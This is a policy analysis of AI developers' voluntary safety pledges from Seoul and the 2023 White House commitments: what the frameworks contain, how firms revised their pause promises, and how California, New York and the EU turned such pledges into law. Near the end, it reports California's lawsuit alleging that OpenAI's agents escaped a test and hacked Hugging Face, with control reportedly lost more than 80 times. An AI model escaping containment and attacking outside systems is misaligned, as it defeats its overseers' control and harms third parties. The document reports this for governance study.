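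A few of the other absences matter less. Inflection, for example, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it had little frontier development left for a pledge to cover.

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul itself, although the organisers had approached others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the others lacked interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. More companies joined when the text was updated in July 2025.

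Chinese developers may see their own regulators as the proper audience for safety information, since Chinese rules already require security assessments before public release. But those assessments mostly concern content, and the Seoul pledge calls for publication. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Five companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also lack frameworks, so the problem is not specific to China.

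### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out most of what it had promised. METR's December 2025 edition compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements. The table shows the three elements that matter most for the promise to stop, and each framework's total out of nine.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Elements, out of 9 |
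|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 4 |

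A framework needs all three of these elements to carry out the Seoul promise to stop, and only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three. Cohere's had none. It concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which matter to the businesses that buy Cohere's models but are mostly not the catastrophic risks governments had in mind.

All twelve frameworks name some safeguards against misuse, and all but Naver's describe how the company will protect its model weights from theft. The more detailed ones link particular safeguards to particular capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends stricter protection against theft for a model that could speed up AI research, and stricter still for one that could automate it.

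METR recorded whether each element was present, which is much easier to establish than whether it would restrain anyone. For example, it found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute looked more closely at five of the companies and found large differences in outside review. Anthropic promised to commission a review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. OpenAI's framework included independent audits of security controls, while the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described no audits.

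A numerical threshold can also look firmer than it is. xAI had the most quantitative framework of the five, with score limits on tests of biological and chemical knowledge and of loss of control. But it did not link those limits to specific safeguards or name anyone who would decide on a release, and it said a model's benefits might outweigh a risk found by a test. OpenAI described its thresholds mostly in words but had a clearer procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can reject that advice, even though they are under the most commercial pressure, and a committee of the board oversees them.

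The institute's seven reviewers gave Anthropic a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades also measure more than the Seoul promise. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral had a framework, but Z.ai got a D− and Mistral an F because reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a safety team. The institute's comparison of what each framework contains is therefore more useful than its grades.

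### The White House commitments of 2023

The most systematic study of company pledges covers the older promises to the Biden White House. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point for each indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 cases in all. They disagreed on almost a quarter of the cases, mainly because the promises were vague, and the whole team settled those.

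OpenAI came top with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

| Commitment or part of one | Average score or share of companies | Why it was high or low |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly scored by default |
| Reporting what models can do | 100% | Companies advertise this anyway |
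| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Sharing information with governments | 13% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements giving a government institute access |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The results fit the argument of Downs and his colleagues that parties comply best with promises that cost them little. Every company described its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but few could show that they had protected the weights, which is expensive. (The body of the study also gives 22.9% for the weights, but the companies' individual scores fit the 17% in its summary.)

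The researchers scored only public documents, so a company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences from thieves. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three security points, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

Although the scoring could be harsh, the researchers gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other actions worked against the pledge. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation.

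Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect what they were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges report within about six months on what they have done, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the pledge changed anything.

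### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card (a document describing a model and its tests) on 16 April and a fuller version in late April. In August the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

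The parliamentarians relied on the promises to be transparent, including the one to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks. People had used the model for three weeks before Google published anything about its safety, and the first model card contained little detail. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the British AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks. In the spring it had described the March release as experimental and said that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, which supports Google's position on timing. It also lets companies decide how far to involve outsiders.

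The parliamentarians probably could not have proved a breach of the pledge's wording, but they had a better argument about its purpose. A safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and the label "experimental" made little difference to members of the public who could already use it. They might have done better to cite the White House commitments, in which Google had promised a report for every significant new public release within their scope, although those set no deadline either.

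OpenAI did something similar that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Each company interpreted its own promise, and nobody had the authority to correct it. Requiring reports by the day of release would have prevented the dispute over Gemini, but companies could still argue about which releases need one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

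According to Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, the replacement separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, it will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

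Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Two rival governments considering a joint delay face the same problem. Anthropic's second reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

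Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

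Critics had understood the promise differently. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety promises were worthless. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually with no clear line that forces anyone to react. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

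Williams and Freund at first took a similar view. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fault the company for letting people believe the old promise was binding. A real pause would also have shown governments how seriously the company took the danger. But they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also think a company that blames competition should press harder for regulation.

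The exception in the old policy helps Anthropic answer the charge that it broke its word, but it also means the original promise was weaker than its reputation suggested. Whether Anthropic kept the Seoul commitments is less clear. The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments lets signatories change their "approaches" if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. A critic could argue that giving up an unconditional promise to stop is more than a change in how to keep it.

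Anthropic has kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from 2023 to 2025 and another five since February 2026, the latest taking effect on 8 July (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)). Frequent revision makes the company's promises harder for outsiders to track, though it may be sensible when the technology changes fast.

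Other developers have loosened their promises too. OpenAI did so in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic. Its framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release, provided that it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm and stays more protective than the others. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from earlier promises to pause. Both updated their frameworks in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's change. They may have been following Anthropic or responding to the same competition. METR's comparison from December 2025 predates the 2026 changes, so it now overstates how strong the conditions for halting are.

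By the summer of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they supported some form of pause, but only if their competitors joined. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted any agreement to include American and Chinese developers and to be verifiable. In Seoul, each company had promised to stop regardless of what the others did.

### Whether Seoul caused the frameworks

The Seoul commitments clearly had little influence on three of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the summit, and OpenAI followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the leaders met, so the summit may have affected the date, but the company must have started work on the document earlier. Magic also wrote a framework in 2024, months before it signed the commitments.

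The evidence of an effect is much stronger for the other six companies. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Without a shared deadline, they would probably have published over a year or two. METR's count also stopped rising after the deadline, so companies that missed it seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. The deadline almost certainly affected when these six published, and some of the less prominent developers might not have written a framework without it.

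Few companies that did not sign are suitable for a comparison that would help show whether signing made a difference. Among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signatories had a framework, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not. No Chinese signatory has published a framework either, so the difference may have more to do with China than with signing. However, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese non-profit that did not sign, published a detailed model framework with Concordia AI in July 2025.

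Early adopters generally wrote fuller frameworks. The three that published before Seoul included all nine of METR's elements, while the other nine companies averaged 6.9. The early adopters also got the three highest grades from the Future of Life Institute. But they were among the most advanced developers, with large safety teams and more reason to worry about dangerous capabilities, so their head start may not explain the difference. G42, Meta and Microsoft published later and still included all nine elements. They could draw on Anthropic's policy, which many companies used as a model, according to Williams and Freund. Seoul seems to have helped spread an existing idea, with the less committed companies adopting less complete versions of it.

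A company can also have a framework that does not change how it handles its models. The clearest example of a framework that did is Anthropic's. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the framework's threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger security and more protection against misuse, as the framework required. This is good evidence that a voluntary framework can affect a release, but little evidence that the Seoul pledges had an effect, since Anthropic had already made that promise in 2023.

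A company can also hold back a model without having promised to. In the spring of 2026, a few weeks after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Laws now require some developers to publish and follow a framework, which will make it even harder to isolate the effect of the Seoul promise.

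## When voluntary commitments become law, and when they replace it

California law now requires some AI companies to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. A similar requirement takes effect in New York in January 2027, and the EU's code of practice offers developers a way to meet the AI Act's requirements by writing such a framework. Defenders of voluntary commitments say pledges should work this way, settling a law's terms and testing its practices in advance. Critics reply that a pledge more often reduces the pressure on governments to legislate, so that the law comes late or never.

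### How a pledge could help or hinder a law

Legislators who regulate a new technology from scratch have to guess which rules will work. If companies have already followed a pledge for a year or two, legislators can see which terms were too vague and which procedures were practical. Companies that already do what a bill requires lose little if it passes, so they have less reason to fight it. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, argued roughly this on the day of the White House accord. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he wanted to bring the industry together and find out which self-imposed rules it could work under, and he thought this might lead to some form of certification.

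The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out the opposing argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Winning a law takes money and effort, so an industry can prevent one by volunteering just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 8 units to the public and campaigners would have to spend 5 to get it. They campaign because the net gain is 3. If the industry first makes a pledge worth 4, the law would add only another 4, so the campaigners give up rather than spend 5.

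In this example the public does slightly better from the pledge (4 units) than from the law (3 after costs). Maxwell and his colleagues found that self-regulation can leave everyone better off once the cost of politics is included. But this depends on companies keeping the pledge after the campaign ends. If they keep only a quarter of it, the public gets 1 unit and the campaigners have to start again. This is a serious weakness for AI pledges, because outsiders can rarely check whether companies are keeping them.

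Governments can also use weak agreements to protect themselves. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argued in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that states sometimes create bodies designed to achieve nothing, so that the public believes somebody is dealing with the problem. One of his examples was the UN Forum on Forests.

### Hazardous chemicals and forests

In the 1980s chemical companies exported pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with few officials who could assess the danger. In 1989 the UN's food and environment agencies introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical told the agencies, which sent importing countries a summary of the evidence. Each importing government then decided whether to accept the chemical, refuse it or accept it with conditions.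 The agencies circulated these decisions, and exporting governments were supposed to make sure their companies respected them.

The European Community made the procedure compulsory for its members in 1992. At the Rio Earth Summit that year, governments called for a binding version by 2000. Negotiations started in 1996, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. It initially covered 27 chemicals, all already in the voluntary procedure.

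The Rio summit also produced a set of forest principles, whose official title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement". Several rich countries had wanted a forest treaty. Malaysia and India led the opposition, arguing that forests were national resources and that countries that had cleared their own should not tell others what to do with theirs unless they paid them. Governments kept discussing a treaty in one UN forum after another, and some changed sides. In 2007 they adopted a second non-binding text, and there is still no global forest treaty.

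The chemicals negotiators could base a treaty on a working procedure, with forms, contact points in national ministries and a list of substances. The forest principles were mostly general statements about what countries should do, so negotiating a treaty in 1993 would have taken almost as much work as in 1991. The European exporters, already bound by their own law, also had a reason to want competitors elsewhere bound by the same rules. No comparable group of countries had accepted costly forest rules and wanted others to do the same.

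Forests were also a harder subject than chemicals. The Rotterdam Convention requires governments to share information and respect one another's import decisions, but it doesn't ban any chemical. A serious forest treaty would have restricted how countries use much of their land. The forest principles are therefore hard to blame for the lack of a treaty. Governments wrote them because they had already failed to agree on one, and would probably have kept disagreeing without them. Dimitrov's argument applies better to the later forums, which let governments appear active for decades.

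### From Seoul to California, New York and Brussels

Like the chemicals procedure, safety frameworks were in use at several companies before any legislature required them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The legislature found that major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

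The Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit for SB 53. In February 2024, three months before the summit, Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill that would have required large developers to write safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits that group's recommendations for the disclosure rules he added to SB 53 in July 2025. Both Wiener and the companies at Seoul drew on frameworks that developers had begun to publish in 2023.

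The table compares the promise to publish a framework with the duty that SB 53 created in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | To publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | To "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework |
| Thresholds | The company sets levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards | The company describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
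| Changing course | Allowed if the company explains why in public | Allowed if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| Safeguards not good enough | The company does not develop or deploy the model | No duty to stop |

The most important addition in SB 53 is that a company must "comply with" its own framework. A company that ignored its framework after Seoul risked only embarrassment, but in California it breaks the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to agree on common thresholds and never did. SB 53 sets a threshold for harm, but companies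 still decide which capabilities would make that harm likely.

The law does not include the promise to stop. A company must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it can still release the model if its framework allows it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

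SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A smaller signatory of the Seoul commitments may therefore have no legal duty to publish one.

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law lacks the prohibition and follows California's more closely. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),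 which argues that requiring transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, preserves more of the Seoul text. A developer that signs the code agrees to define tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when its models might reach that tier. It also agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must find another way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

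The code requires less publication than the Seoul commitments. Signatories give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral AI signed the code but has not published a framework. It may have given the Commission a document that the public has not seen.

### Penalties and first cases

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, with the code |
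|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | From two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
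| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The California penalty, listed in a summary of the act by ZwillGen, another law firm, is small for the companies concerned. The framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum for a company with €10 billion in annual revenue would be €300 million. A California violation could still be expensive if it helped customers or shareholders sue.

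The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI read the framework differently and told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law set a low bar, since a company can adopt any plan it likes and change it, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and the office does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since.

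California has sued OpenAI over a later incident, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. The cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer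 has identified.

If Bonta wins on those grounds, companies that make safety promises could face penalties for misleading ones, even where no AI law requires them to make safety promises. He filed the case only on 16 November, so that idea is still untested.

### The Senate bill and the accord

Events in Washington on 29 September 2026 seem to be the critics' strongest evidence. The White House accord, with its four layers of company controls and audits, suggests that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". On the same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory.

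Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner sought unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. The bill did not yet have a number, and the Senate never voted on it.

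According to Roll Call, Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He also pointed to the race with China. His reasons did not include the accord, whose text the White House released later that day. He could have known it was coming, but his objections long predated it.

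The Senate was also stuck before the executives arrived. On 11 September, senators were disagreeing about how far a law should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). They were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that there was almost no chance left of a law before the November elections. On the morning of the 29th, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said that their separate talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

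The timing therefore gives little reason to think that the accord stopped the bill. California also served a subpoena on OpenAI that day, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and the accord is very unlikely to have caused that.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are better evidence that politicians can use a pledge in place of a law. Outside the White House after the meeting, he resisted calls for regulation, made no commitment to legislate, and praised the industry's statement of principles and its layers of review. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump rejected calls for "guardrails" on the day he signed a text that mentioned future laws. But both men had been reluctant to regulate before the accord, so it may have given them a convenient argument without changing what they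 did. Other Republicans were not persuaded that pledges were enough. In an article published that day, Senator Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing before release.

### Binding rivals, and freezing a weak standard

A company that keeps a burdensome pledge has a reason to want a law, because a law also binds competitors that ignored the pledge. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that developers might otherwise cut back their safety disclosures in order to compete. The same fear later led it to drop its promise to pause. A company may also support a law that adds no burden for it but some for smaller rivals, though SB 53's revenue threshold makes that less of a worry in California.

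Companies can use pledges to avoid laws too. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. There was a reasonable case for this, since duplicate paperwork doesn't improve safety. But a company could then have complied with state law by signing a voluntary federal agreement that it might have helped to write.

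Legislating early is also risky, because a law is harder to revise than a pledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way round this problem, because it lets companies design their own precautions and uses their disclosures to give the state better evidence for later rules. The bill also requires the state's technology department to advise on updating the law's scope, according to the California Legislature's analysis. These measures are sensible, but legislators still have to act on the evidence. New York's amendments suggest that they may copy an existing law instead of improving on it.

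Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Bold commitments that used to bring good publicity now bring legal risk, so vague ones are safer. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed the incentive.

The Rotterdam Convention shows that a binding agreement can be harder to update than a voluntary one. Under the voluntary procedure, the two UN agencies could add chemicals on expert advice, but the treaty requires consensus among its parties. Since 2006, a few governments have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, although the treaty's experts recommended listing it.

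A US federal law could have a similar effect by preventing states from passing stronger laws. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, that would override state AI laws for three years, which is longer than the time since the Seoul summit.
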